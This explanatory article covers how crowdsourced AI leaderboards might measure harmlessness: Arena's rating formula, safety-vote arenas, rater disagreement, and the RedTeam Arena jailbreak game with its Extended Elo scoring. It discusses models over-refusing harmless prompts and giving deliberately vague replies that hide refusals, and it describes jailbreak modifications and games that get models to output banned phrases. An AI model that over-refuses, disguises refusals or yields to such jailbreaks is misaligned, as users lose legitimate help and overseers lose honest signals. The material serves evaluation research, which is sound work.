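# Adding harmlessness to crowdsourced AI model rankings

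## How preference arenas rate models and where harmlessness drops out

Crowdsourced AI model rankings are public leaderboards that order AI models by users' votes. The best known belongs to Arena, a company that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research group LMSYS, and later used the name LMArena. Visitors to its site enter any prompt, read answers from two models whose names are hidden, and pick the answer they prefer. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models on its text leaderboard, based on 9,241,799 votes.

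A preference leaderboard like this measures which answers people like better. Harmlessness, the degree to which a model avoids output or actions that could hurt the user or others, is a different property, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Several groups have tried to add harmlessness to public rankings through votes on safety, contests in which the public tries to make models misbehave, automated judges, and separate safety leaderboards. The problems each approach has to fix depend on how votes become ratings.

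### From a prompt to a rating

Arena calls each comparison a battle. The visitor writes a prompt, the site draws two models, and their answers appear side by side as Model A and Model B. The visitor can keep chatting with both before voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) lists the four voting options: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote, so that a famous name can't sway it. Arena's *FAQ* adds that votes don't count towards the rankings if the visitor already knows the models' names.

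*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the platform asks people to compare answers instead of grading them because it is hard to hold many strangers to one grading rubric, while anyone can say which of two answers is better. The founders also left the prompt box empty to collect the questions people really have.

To get from votes to a leaderboard, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It gives every competitor a single strength score and predicts the result of any pairing from the difference between the two scores. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, the formula for models i and j with ratings Ri and Rj is:

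P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rj − Ri)/400))

When a model rated 1,500 faces one rated 1,400, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to the power −0.25 is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is 0.64, so the stronger model should win about 64 percent of the time. A gap of 200 points gives 76 percent, and equal ratings give 50. Adding 300 points to every rating doesn't change the predictions, because they depend only on the gaps.

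The gaps at the top are small. On 22 November, Arena's leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, was rated 1,527 and the runner-up, Gemini 4 Argon, 1,520, which gives the leader a 51 percent chance of winning a battle between them. Against the small Granite 4.1 8B, rated 1,305, the leader's chance is 78 percent.

Arena calculates ratings from votes by running the formula backwards. Suppose there are only two models, and A beats B 54 times, loses 26 times and ties 20 times. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss, so the score is 64 to 36 and the rating gap is 400 × log10(64/36), or about 100 points. With hundreds of models, each rating depends on all the others, so a computer searches for the set of ratings that makes the recorded votes most probable.

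The first leaderboard, which Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) published in *Chatbot Arena* from 4,700 votes on nine models, used the rating method from chess. That method adjusts two players' ratings after each game, so recent games count more. This suits chess players, who improve and decline, but most models stay fixed after release, and the platform has the full history of battles. In December 2023, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) update therefore announced a move to Bradley-Terry, which ignores the order of the games and gave steadier ratings. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model now needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard, and the calculation reweights battles so that models shown more often gain no advantage from it.

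The formula has no term for the prompt, so a model that wins on recipes and loses on requests for malware gets one score that mixes the two in whatever proportion visitors happen to send them. Arena can add terms to the fit, but none of the following corrections concerns harm. LMSYS (2024) published a version of the ranking that controls for answer length and for formatting such as headers, bold text and lists. In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had turned into battles. It corrected for two biases it found in those votes, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the chat.

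### What the voter is in no position to see

A refusal is a reply that declines a request, and over-refusal is declining a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Red teaming is looking for a model's weaknesses by trying to make it break its rules. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what it ought to refuse. A grader is an automated judge of harm, either a safety classifier (a model trained to label text) or an LLM judge (a general-purpose language model that applies written criteria).

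Suppose a visitor asks for a message that poses as a bank to collect passwords, and one model writes it while the other declines. The visitor votes on the two answers, but the people who would receive the message do not. Arena's *How It Works* page tells voters to decide which answer "best fits your needs", and by that standard a visitor who picks the phishing message has voted correctly.

Most voters want nothing of the kind, but they can still miss harm, including harm to themselves. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students re-judge 160 battles blind, checking facts with a search engine as they went. The crowd agreed with these experts 72 to 83 percent of the time, and the experts agreed with each other somewhat more often. The paper puts most of that difference down to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. So a confident wrong answer about a drug dose can win its battle.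 (The exercise also tested only whether the crowd prefers what careful readers prefer, so it is no evidence on whether either group notices danger.)

Comparing two answers also hides harm that they share. In Chen and colleagues' simple model of voting, the voter picks whichever answer seems better, or rejects both if neither meets a private threshold of quality. If both models write the fraudulent message, the better-written one gets the vote and the harm cancels out. Voters can choose "both are bad", but those verdicts barely affect the ranking. Across 1.26 million votes on pairs of unchanged models, from May 2023 to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" verdicts on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, when the data are densest, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat. If every model on the board became more harmful at the same pace, the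 ratings would probably look just as they do now.

Harmful requests are also rare. An automated moderation tool flagged 3 percent of user requests in Chiang and colleagues' data, so even voters who cared a great deal about safety would rarely have a chance to show it. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method overlooks the models' "safety aspects" and say that a parallel mechanism to evaluate safety may be necessary.

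### What refusing costs a model

The clearest measurement of the problem is in Pasch's *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025), which covers 49,938 single-prompt Chatbot Arena battles. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand, trained a classifier on them, and used it to sort every answer into five types. These include refusals, which withhold the answer, and disclaimers, which give an answer with a caveat. Both can be made for ethical reasons or technical ones, such as having no live data.

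| Type of answer | Share of answers | Win | Loss | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals won 4 percent of the time against normal answers. Some of that penalty is surely fair, because the moderation tool found nothing unsafe in 70 percent of the prompts that models refused on ethical grounds, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Voters were therefore often punishing over-refusal. But refusals won only 11 percent of the time even when the tool flagged the prompt. If ties count as half a win, the table implies that a model that refused three more prompts in every hundred would lose roughly five rating points, nearly the gap between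 first and second place in November 2026.

These are correlations, and Pasch's voters were a self-selected crowd. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, comes closer to measuring cause and effect. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers near-identical prompts, and Kireyev compared what users did next. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and chat log with enough data, a refusal clearly reduced the chance that the user sent another message, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. For Koala-13b, a raw gap of 21 points shrank to 3 after adjustment for the prompt. Continuing a chat is not voting, so the study cannot correct Pasch's win rates, but it gives reason to expect the penalty for refusing to vary a good deal by model and audience. A refusal by GPT-4o reduced the chance of another message by 7.6 points in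 general traffic and by 2.9 in a sample weighted towards risky prompts.

### What a remedy has to supply

A ranking that accounts for harm needs four parts: prompts, a contest, a judge of harm, and a scoring rule. Preference arenas have all four in some form. Visitors write the prompts, the contest is the battle, the visitor who wrote the prompt is the judge, and the scoring rule is Bradley-Terry. Replacing only one of these parts is rarely enough to make the ranking account for harm.

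Few dangerous prompts turn up on their own, so someone has to write them, collect them, or invite the public to invent them. The prompt set also needs harmless prompts, especially ones that sound alarming, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

Besides comparing two models, a contest can pit a model against a person trying to jailbreak it. The natural result is then who won or how many attempts the jailbreak took. A contest can also be a long task in which the model acts on a computer and the harm comes from those actions.

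Above all, the person who wanted the harmful answer should not be the judge. Other members of the public can vote on which answer is safer, specialists can rule on subjects where the public would be guessing, and automated graders can handle more answers than any group of people could read. All of them make errors, and those errors affect the ranking.

The scoring rule turns the verdicts into numbers and sets the penalty for a harmful answer relative to a needless refusal. It also determines whether the safety score appears on a separate leaderboard or counts toward the headline rating, the single score by which a leaderboard orders its models by default. Arena chose a separate leaderboard in October 2026 with its Alignment Index, which it computes from records of models working as agents.

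## People as judges of harm: crowd votes and specialists

The simplest way to add harmlessness to the rankings is to keep the battle but ask voters which answer is safer, or which model handled a dangerous request better. The Bradley-Terry formula can turn those votes into a safety rating. Researchers were doing something similar a year before the first public arena opened.

### One score for help, another for harm

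*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, collected separate human judgments of helpfulness and harm to train a chatbot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a preference model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot is trained to give answers that the preference model scores highly. Paid crowdworkers did two separate tasks on almost the same screen. For helpfulness, they asked a model for any kind of help with text and, at every turn of the chat, picked the more helpful and honest of two answers. For harmlessness, they tried to get the model to produce toxic language or help with something like planning a bank robbery (known as red teaming), and picked the *more harmful* answer. The core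 dataset holds about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 from red teaming.

Crowdworkers also compared different models by chatting with two at once, which gave each model one Elo score for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Models trained only on helpfulness were far easier to red-team. Models trained on both sets of judgements were much less harmful and still very helpful.

The preference model tests show why a single vote can't measure both helpfulness and harmlessness. A model trained mostly on helpfulness choices did much worse than chance at predicting harmlessness choices, and the reverse was also true. Guessing would be right half the time, so these models were systematically picking the wrong answer. When the prompt is an attack, the answer that helps the user most is usually the harmful one, so collecting more ordinary preference votes would not help build a harmlessness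 ranking.

Bai and colleagues had workers vote for the more harmful answer. In early versions workers picked the least harmful one, and some got confused because they were trying to provoke harm and reward its absence at the same time. The direction of the vote makes no difference to a leaderboard, which can count a vote for "more harmful" as a loss. It does affect the chat, which continues from whichever answer the worker picks. Picking the worse answer each time makes the conversation steadily worse, so the data contain many examples of what a model shouldn't do and very few of good replies deep in a hostile exchange. Bai and colleagues recommend that others have people mostly pick the better answer.

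Anthropic also found that roughly 20 workers had produced about 80 percent of its data. It kept the workers who wrote sophisticated and varied conversations, without checking whether their judgments matched anyone else's, and let them decide for themselves what "harmful" meant.

### TSArena and Libra's Safety Arena

Two public sites have since asked visitors to judge models on safety. One is TSArena (The Safety Arena), which appeared in 2026. It works much like Arena, except that the site supplies adversarial prompts and visitors vote on which model handled the situation better. The prompts fall into 12 categories, including jailbreak resistance, medical misinformation, financial fraud, child safety, self-harm and privacy. The models come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, xAI and others.

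This replaces a preference arena's prompts, question and judge. The visitor didn't ask for the phishing message and has no use for it, so the conflict of interest in an ordinary battle mostly disappears. But a single vote still covers both safety and usefulness, and "handled better" leaves each visitor to decide how to weigh them. Two people can agree on which answer is more dangerous and still vote differently because one of them minds a preachy refusal more. Some categories, such as truthfulness and balanced judgment, also make the vote partly a measure of general quality.

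Libra's Safety Arena has visitors vote separately on which of two anonymous models is more helpful and which is safer, with ties allowed in both votes. It comes from LibrAI, a start-up at MBZUAI, an artificial intelligence university in Abu Dhabi. *Libra-Leaderboard* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced it in December 2024 as the public half of a larger safety leaderboard. A visitor types a prompt and can apply one or more of 12 built-in modifications, which rewrite the prompt using known jailbreak techniques. After both models answer, the visitor votes and picks one model to continue the conversation with. Tutorials explain the attacks and what to look for in an answer.

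The modifications matter because most people are not skilled attackers, and a plain harmful request would usually produce two refusals. Visitors vote separately on helpfulness and safety, so someone who wanted the harmful answer can say it was more helpful and still mark it as less safe. The votes are harder to interpret because each question has a button for an "AI Analysis" of the two answers, and a visitor who presses it before voting may record a language model's opinion.

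Neither site has yet produced conclusive evidence of how well public safety votes work. LibrAI planned to feed the votes into its leaderboard, which merges safety and capability into one score, but the first release ranked its 26 models on 57 test datasets alone because the arena had gathered too little data. In MBZUAI's *Highlighting LLM safety* (2025), published in February, LibrAI's chief technology officer Haonan Li said that the leaderboard reflected the arena's scoring. The conference version of the paper, which Li, Han and colleagues (2025) published in April, still reported that the arena had too little data. The company also planned to turn parts of the arena into a game and was building an evaluation product for organisations. No ranking based on the Safety Arena's votes appears to have followed. TSArena is newer. Its developers say the number of votes for each pair of models is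 still growing, and they don't yet have expert reviewers or a weighted score.

### When both models refuse

The screenshot Li and colleagues use to illustrate the Safety Arena shows a weakness in its voting. Someone has asked for a copy of the news company Bloomberg's internal legal documents, with two modifications applied. GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B both apologise, decline, and offer to help with general legal questions. One calls the documents confidential and proprietary, and the other says it is important to respect privacy. The recorded vote rates A more helpful and B safer. It is hard to see how a voter could have separated them on safety, but Bradley-Terry would count that vote the same as one between a refusal and a working fraud script.

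Bai and colleagues had run into the same limit in training. They thought a model could probably score very well on harmlessness by answering every attack with something like "I can't answer that," which is easy to learn and then hard to improve on. At one stage, their models recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers wanted a model that would explain why a request is harmful and perhaps try to talk the person out of it, and they nicknamed such a model a "hostage negotiator".

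One fix is to give voters a tie-breaking rule. In the crowd tests for Anthropic's *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), the instructions told workers to prefer the less evasive answer when both were harmless. This stops a model from winning with flat refusals, but it also makes the harmlessness score depend partly on helpfulness. One of the models tested became less helpful during training, and its harmlessness rating fell too, partly because of this rule. Someone who saw only that rating could have concluded that the model had become more dangerous.

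Without a rule, voters fall back on how a refusal sounds. TSArena's developers worry that people will reward refusals that sound confident over ones that are thoughtful. The nearest evidence comes from Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, who ran a controlled experiment with 480 people in the United States. Each participant read a neutral-looking request along with a motive for making it, either innocent or malicious. One request, for example, asked for classic jokes, either for a coffee-table book or to find material that could offend particular groups. The participant then saw a reply that GPT-4o had written in advance and rated it on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, frustration and ethical appropriateness. The replies came in five styles:

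- a direct refusal with no reason
- a refusal with an explanation
- a redirection to a safer related topic
- partial compliance, which gives general information without anything the user could act on
- full compliance

Participants liked full compliance best, even when their assigned motive was malicious. Partial compliance was the most popular form of refusal, and it lowered every positive measure by less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Explanations and redirections fell between the two. Participants with a malicious motive reacted more negatively to refusals than those with an innocent one. Participants' views of what the model should have done depended more on what it did than on why they were asking.

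That last result is a problem for a vote on which model "handled it better", because voters seem to adjust their standard to the answers in front of them. The popularity of partial compliance is a different problem. Zheng and colleagues define it as a reply that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete and never says that it is refusing. If safety voters also prefer such replies, a safety arena would push developers towards models that hide their refusals.

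The experiment differs from a safety vote in several ways. The participants were playing a role, and nobody could check how well they kept it up. They rated one answer at a time as the person who had asked, whereas a TSArena visitor compares two answers to someone else's question. The researchers had also checked that every reply was harmless, so the study shows how people feel about harmless help given to someone with bad intentions, not how they would vote on an answer that is dangerous in itself. The experiment did not test confidence either, so the developers' worry remains a reasonable guess.

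### How many votes it takes

TSArena reported 500 battles across its 12 categories. If each battle is one vote, that makes about 42 votes per category. Suppose two models are equally safe and a category's 42 votes all happen to fall on that pair. The usual 95 percent margin of error for a share is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 42) ≈ 0.15

so the observed win rate could easily land anywhere between 35 and 65 percent. On the Elo scale a 65 percent win rate corresponds to 400 × log10(0.65/0.35), or about 107 points. That is nearly half the gap between the top of Arena's text leaderboard and the small Granite 4.1 8B. Two equally safe models could look that far apart by luck.

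The margin of error is wider in practice because the votes are spread across different pairs of models. With ten models, each would take part in only about eight of a category's 42 battles, and the margin on its win rate would be around 34 points. Narrowing the margin to 5 points for a single pair of models takes about 384 votes per category, or about 4,600 across all 12.

The figure of 500 is ambiguous because it may count the pairs of answers that the site prepared for voting. The number of votes could then be much higher or much lower, but more votes would solve only part of the problem. If a thousand people judged each of 42 prepared pairs in a category, the site would have a very precise measure of which answer the public prefers in each pair. But each model would still have answered at most a few dozen prompts, so the margin of error on how the models would do with new prompts would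 barely change.

Small arenas collect few votes, but they can filter out careless ones. *RSI Arena* (2026), a preference arena that ran for four days at the COLM language-modelling conference in San Francisco and online, counted a vote only if the voter had spent enough time to read both answers, and dropped every vote from browsers that mostly failed this test. In the second stage, 1,319 of 1,444 votes passed, and voters passed 161 of 167 attention checks. From the third day, the site also sent more battles to models with close ratings, where an extra vote is most informative. A safety arena could easily copy these methods. It would probably need the reading-time check more than a preference arena does, because the dangerous part of an answer may be one line near the end.

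### How far people agree about harm

Even careful voters disagree about what is harmful. The usual measure is inter-rater agreement, the share of cases in which two people judging the same item give the same verdict. The raw percentage can mislead because some agreement happens by chance. If two raters each label 90 percent of answers safe at random, without reading them, they will agree about 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

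A common correction, Cohen's kappa, takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and divides by the largest improvement over chance that was possible:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For raters who each call 90 percent of answers safe, a raw agreement of 85 percent gives a kappa of only 0.17.

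This helps in judging whether to ask about helpfulness and harmlessness separately. *Safe RLHF* (2023), a later training project, compared crowdworkers who judged the two qualities separately with crowdworkers who gave one overall verdict. It also kept separate Elo scores for the two qualities. The table converts its figures, and the agreement Bai and colleagues found between Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers, assuming that chance alone would produce 50 percent agreement.

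| Who judged what | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| *Safe RLHF*, helpfulness only | 69.0% | 0.38 |
| *Safe RLHF*, safety only | 66.5% | 0.33 |
| *Safe RLHF*, one combined question | 61.7% | 0.23 |
| Bai and colleagues, researchers against crowdworkers | about 63% | 0.26 |

Splitting the question raised safety agreement from 0.23 to 0.33, which supports using two votes, as Libra does, over TSArena's one. Agreement is still low, though. Raters who agree two times in three will produce many contradictory votes, so a ranking needs more votes to average them out.

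*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), from Google Research, is the largest study of this disagreement. Most safety datasets use three to five raters per item. For one part of DICES, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations, in which a person had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The raters, recruited for a balance of age and ethnic groups, each answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, political content and policy violations. A single "yes" made the verdict unsafe. The researchers removed 19 raters for suspiciously fast work or for giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 verdicts on each conversation. About 60 percent of verdicts were safe, 33 percent unsafe and 6 percent unsure.

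Trust and safety specialists at Google also labelled every conversation, with one expert giving a verdict and a pool of five checking it. The crowd's majority vote differed from the expert label on 34 percent of conversations. In 30 percent, the experts chose unsafe and the crowd chose safe, with the reverse in 4 percent. This suggests that majority voting by the public misses harm far more often than it over-reports it.

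Some of that 30 percent comes from the difference between company policy and ordinary opinion, rather than from dangers the crowd overlooked. The Google experts write the guidelines that raters follow, and those guidelines cover things like endorsing a brand or taking a side on a polarising topic, which many people wouldn't call unsafe. A majority label can also hide a large minority. If 45 of the 104 raters thought a conversation was unsafe, the crowd's label would still be "safe".

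Small panels make this worse. Suppose 40 percent of people would call a conversation unsafe. The majority of a randomly drawn panel of three will call it unsafe about 35 percent of the time, and the majority of a panel of five about 32 percent, so roughly one panel in three will disagree with most of the public. An arena battle usually has only one judge. Individual differences average out over thousands of battles, but if a safety arena has only a few dozen votes in each category, its published results will be close to the opinions of the particular people who voted.

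The makeup of the crowd matters too. Aroyo and colleagues measured agreement within ethnic groups in two ways and got different results. Latine raters agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did when measured by inter-rater reliability, which corrects for chance agreement. White raters agreed most when measured by the share of raters who chose the most popular response. A group that rates most conversations as safe will tend to score high on the second measure whether or not its members agree about the hard cases. The paper's broader finding is that a diverse pool of raters disagrees much more, which is a reason to question treating high agreement as proof of good raters.

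### What specialists add

One response to disagreement is to choose judges to fit the harm. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tested this at Google DeepMind in *STAR*. Over one month, 225 red teamers held 8,360 conversations with a single proprietary model, and 286 people rated them. Medical professionals judged attacks that sought medical misinformation, and professional fact-checkers judged those about public affairs. Members of the targeted group judged attacks that sought hate speech or stereotypes, because the researchers considered living with a stereotype a form of expertise about it. For comparison, raters from outside the group judged some of the same conversations, and the researchers report that group members gave more sensitive ratings.

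Two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale for whether the model had broken the rule in question, and each explained why. If their ratings were two or more points apart, a third person with the same kind of expertise read the conversation and both explanations, then gave a third rating. The dataset keeps all three ratings. This takes more work than recording a vote of A, B or tie, but unlike those votes, it shows whether raters disagreed because one missed something or because both understood the answer and still differed.

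Weidinger and colleagues also sorted conversations from their own project, two earlier red-teaming efforts and a set that real users had flagged for bad behaviour into 20 themes. Requests for help with malicious acts made up 797 of the 3,767 conversations from Anthropic's earlier red teaming, but 13 of the 3,165 that users had flagged. Ordinary advice and recommendations accounted for 954 of the user-flagged conversations and 20 of Anthropic's. Malicious prompts are still useful, because users don't flag everything that harms them and the victims of a fraud never see the chat in which someone planned it. But the people who write a fixed prompt list like TSArena's largely decide which harms a safety ranking can detect.

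Medicine is an obvious place for specialist judges. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an arena open only to clinicians. US users sign in through the medical network Doximity or with the number that identifies licensed providers. They ask their own questions and vote on the answers in ordinary battles. By 1 November 2025, after about eight months, 357 clinicians had cast 1,571 votes on 12 models. They spent a mean of two and a half minutes on each pair of answers, and a median of 55 seconds.

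Their explanations point to errors a lay voter would miss. One clinician rejected an answer about a microscope image because it described a cell feature that wasn't there. Another noticed that a model had cited a reference that does not exist.

Specialist votes also accumulate slowly. Nine of the ten models with enough votes to rank had margins of error of roughly 30 to 55 rating points either side, and the tenth, Gemini 1.5 Flash, had a margin of 251 points below and 151 above. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking led GPT-4o by 25 points, a gap that could well be due to chance. All these votes went into a single ranking, and splitting them by type of harm would leave very few for each type.

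A bigger difficulty is that MedArena asks clinicians which answer they prefer. Of the 153 votes that came with a reason, about a third cited depth and detail, and only about a fifth cited accuracy. Answers with more bold text did better, even among doctors, though adjusting for style left the ranking mostly unchanged. Wu and colleagues warn that persuasive but incorrect answers could win more than they should. An expert can spot a dangerous answer, but the ranking reflects the danger only if the expert is asked about it. STAR asked its medical professionals whether the model had broken a safety rule. No one seems to have combined these approaches in a public arena where clinicians say which of two answers is more likely to hurt a patient.

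Finding enough specialists may be easier than MedArena's vote total suggests. *SciArena*, which compares models on questions about the scientific literature, has collected over 19,000 votes from researchers on 44 models, or roughly 860 appearances per model, against about 260 in MedArena. Its voters also judge the quality of answers, so it shows only that experts will vote in large numbers on their own questions.

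## RedTeam Arena: rating players, prompts and models together

Votes on safety are slow to collect, and even careful people disagree on how to vote. In September 2024 the Chatbot Arena team tried a game with a clearer result. A player attacks a model, and the result is whether the model outputs a particular phrase.

### The Bad Words game

LMSYS's post *RedTeam Arena* (13 September 2024) announced a website of the same name for jailbreaking games. In the first game, Bad Words, the site picks a model and a rude phrase at random, and the player tries to get the model to say the phrase. Players have 60 seconds, according to the project's README. LMSYS built the site with Pliny, a pseudonymous jailbreaker, and BASI, an online jailbreaking community. Thousands of people were already playing when the post came out, and a leaderboard ranked the best of them.

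The game avoids some of the trouble with safety votes. A program can check whether the phrase appears, so nobody has to decide how harmful an answer is. Players produce useful evidence by trying to win, even if they don't care about safety. Because the site picks the model, they can't climb the leaderboard by choosing models that are easy to beat. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who helps run Chatbot Arena, told the podcast Latent Space that it is hard to measure which of the arena's users are better than others, but easier in red teaming, where "you either win or you lose".

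The same results can therefore rate the players, the models and the phrases. (LMSYS calls the target phrases "prompts", but players also type prompts, so "phrase" is clearer.)

### Extended Elo, step by step

The Bradley-Terry formula behind the preference leaderboard can also be written with the number e in place of 10. If each side has a strength β, the chance that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = e^βi / (e^βi + e^βj)

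The curve is the same and only the units differ. One unit of strength equals about 174 points on the Elo scale.

In Bad Words the player's opponent has two parts, because some models are more stubborn than others and some phrases are fouler than others. LMSYS's method, which it named Extended Elo "for lack of a better term", adds the two strengths together:

P(player wins) = e^βplayer / (e^βplayer + e^(βmodel + βphrase))

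Dividing the top and bottom by e^βplayer gives

P(player wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(βmodel + βphrase − βplayer))

so the chance depends only on how far the combined strength of model and phrase exceeds the player's. Take a player with strength 0.5, a model with 0.8 and a phrase with 0.3. The opponent's total is 1.1, the gap is 0.6, e^0.6 is about 1.82, and 1/2.82 is 0.35. The player should win about 35 percent of the time.

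The site updates the ratings after every round. It first scores how badly the formula predicted the result, using a measure called binary cross-entropy loss. If p is the predicted chance of a player win, the loss is −ln(p) when the player wins and −ln(1 − p) when the player loses, so a surprising result produces a large loss. Each strength then moves a small step in the direction that would have reduced the loss:

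new β = old β − η × (slope of the loss with respect to β)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. For this formula the slopes are simple. Let y be 1 if the player won and 0 if not. The slope is p − y for the player and y − p for the model and the phrase, which gives

- player: add η × (y − p)
- model: subtract η × (y − p)
- phrase: subtract η × (y − p)

Suppose the player in the example wins and η is 0.1. The surprise, y − p, is 1 − 0.354 = 0.646, so the player's rating rises by 0.065 to 0.565, while the model's falls to 0.735 and the phrase's to 0.235. The player's chance of winning a rematch would be 40 percent. If the player had lost, their rating would have dropped by 0.035, and the model's and the phrase's would each have risen by 0.035. These changes are smaller because a loss was the more likely outcome.

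This is the Elo update from chess with a third rating added for the phrase. Each round changes all three ratings, so the gap between the two sides changes by three steps instead of the two in chess.

Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, set out the general method, in which either side can have any number of parts. A separate project, Agent Arena, used a version of it to rate models, tools and software frameworks together. The three researchers normally multiply strengths by 400 and add 1,000 for display, so the player, model and phrase in the example would appear as 1,200, 1,320 and 1,120. Taken literally, that conversion doesn't match the Elo scale. A lead of 100 displayed points would be 0.25 units of strength, or a 56 percent chance of winning, whereas the same lead on Arena's preference leaderboard means a 64 percent chance.

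### Why adding the strengths saves data

LMSYS could have used ordinary Elo by treating every combination of model and phrase as a separate opponent. But a site with 20 models and 500 phrases would then have 10,000 opponents, and after 50,000 rounds each would have appeared in about five, far too few to rate it. Extended Elo needs only 520 strengths for the same site, one for each model and one for each phrase. Each model would have appeared in about 2,500 rounds and each phrase in about 100.

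With M models and R phrases, there are M × R combinations but only M + R strengths to estimate. Doubling both the models and the phrases quadruples the number of combinations but only doubles the number of strengths.

The separate strengths also make the ratings fairer. With one score per combination, nobody could tell whether the model or the phrase made a round hard. Under Extended Elo, a model that draws mild phrases is expected to lose more rounds, and a loss to an expert lowers its rating less than a loss to a beginner. When a new model joins, the site already has a rough estimate of how hard each phrase is.

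The saving is smaller than it looks because players need ratings too. If 5,000 people play those 50,000 rounds, each plays about ten. Ten updates at a learning rate of 0.1 move a player's rating by less than one unit, and usually by much less. So an expert on a new account is rated like a beginner at first, and every model they beat loses more rating points than it should.

The ratings also have no absolute meaning. If the site added 0.2 to every model's rating and subtracted 0.2 from every phrase's, all the predictions would stay the same. The gap between two models' ratings is meaningful, but the 0.8 and 0.3 in the example don't show that the model did more than the phrase to stop the player.

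### What the formula leaves out

Adding the strengths works only if the gap between two models is the same for every phrase. This seems unlikely, because developers train their models to different rules. Suppose model A swears freely but firmly refuses slurs, and model B is middling on both:

| How often an average player wins | Mild insult | Slur | Equal mix of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 20% | 45% |
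| Model B | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A is much easier to break than B on mild insults and much harder on slurs, but with an equal mix of the two, Extended Elo would rate A slightly harder to break on both. If more than 60 percent of the phrases were mild insults, it would rate B harder to break, even though neither model had changed.

Neither the launch post nor Angelopoulos and colleagues' write-up tests this assumption on results from the game. One fix would be to give each model a separate strength for each type of phrase. With ten types, the imaginary site would need 700 strengths, still far fewer than 10,000. Giving each player a single strength probably causes the same problem, since someone who knows a trick that works on one company's models will do much better against those models than against others.

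### Ratings that keep moving

LMSYS dropped chess-style updating from its preference leaderboard in December 2023, but RedTeam Arena brought it back. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the fact that such scores never converge as both a benefit and a drawback. The scores adapt when conditions change, but they don't settle on the true strengths, whereas a calculation over the full history does if those strengths are fixed.

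The size of the problem depends on the learning rate, which the launch post doesn't give. At the example's rate of 0.1, a model's rating would fluctuate around its true value by about √(0.1/2), or 0.22 units, even if the players, phrases and model never changed. That is nearly 40 points on the Elo scale, more than five times the gap between the top two models on Arena's text leaderboard, and playing more rounds wouldn't reduce it. A smaller learning rate would, but the ratings would take longer to catch up with an improving player.

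Players improve and share what they learn. Suppose a new trick spreads and everyone on the imaginary site suddenly plays better. Only the players have changed, but each surprising win also lowers the ratings of a model and a phrase, each by as much as it raises the player's. Each model plays 250 times as many rounds as each player, so at first about 96 percent of the adjustment would fall on the models, and they would all seem weaker. The gaps between active models would remain, but a model retired before the trick spread would keep its old score and rank above newer models that were no easier to break.

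A more careful design would use the running score for the players, who want to see it change after each round, and calculate the models' ratings from the full history.

### How to count a player who gives up

LMSYS scores a game as 1 "if the player won (or forfeited)" and 0 otherwise. Read literally, this means a player who gives up gains rating and the model loses some. Arena's copy of the launch post, *An Open-Source, Community-driven Jailbreaking Platform*, has the same wording. It may be a slip in the post, and the project's scoring code would show which rule the game used.

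How the site counts rounds that players give up on can greatly change a model's rating. Suppose that in 100 rounds against one model, players win 35, lose 45 and give up on 20. If giving up counts as a loss, the players' win rate is 35 percent. If the site ignores those rounds, it is 44 percent. If giving up counts as a win, it is 55 percent, and the model's rating is about 140 points lower on the Elo scale than under the first rule.

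The error would also do the most damage to the ratings of the models that are hardest to break, since people probably give up most often when they are getting nowhere. And players could easily top the leaderboard by quitting every round. Counting a forfeit as a loss has a small drawback, since a player who quits because of an interruption would make the model look tougher than it is, but that seems much less serious.

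### What a rude phrase says about harm

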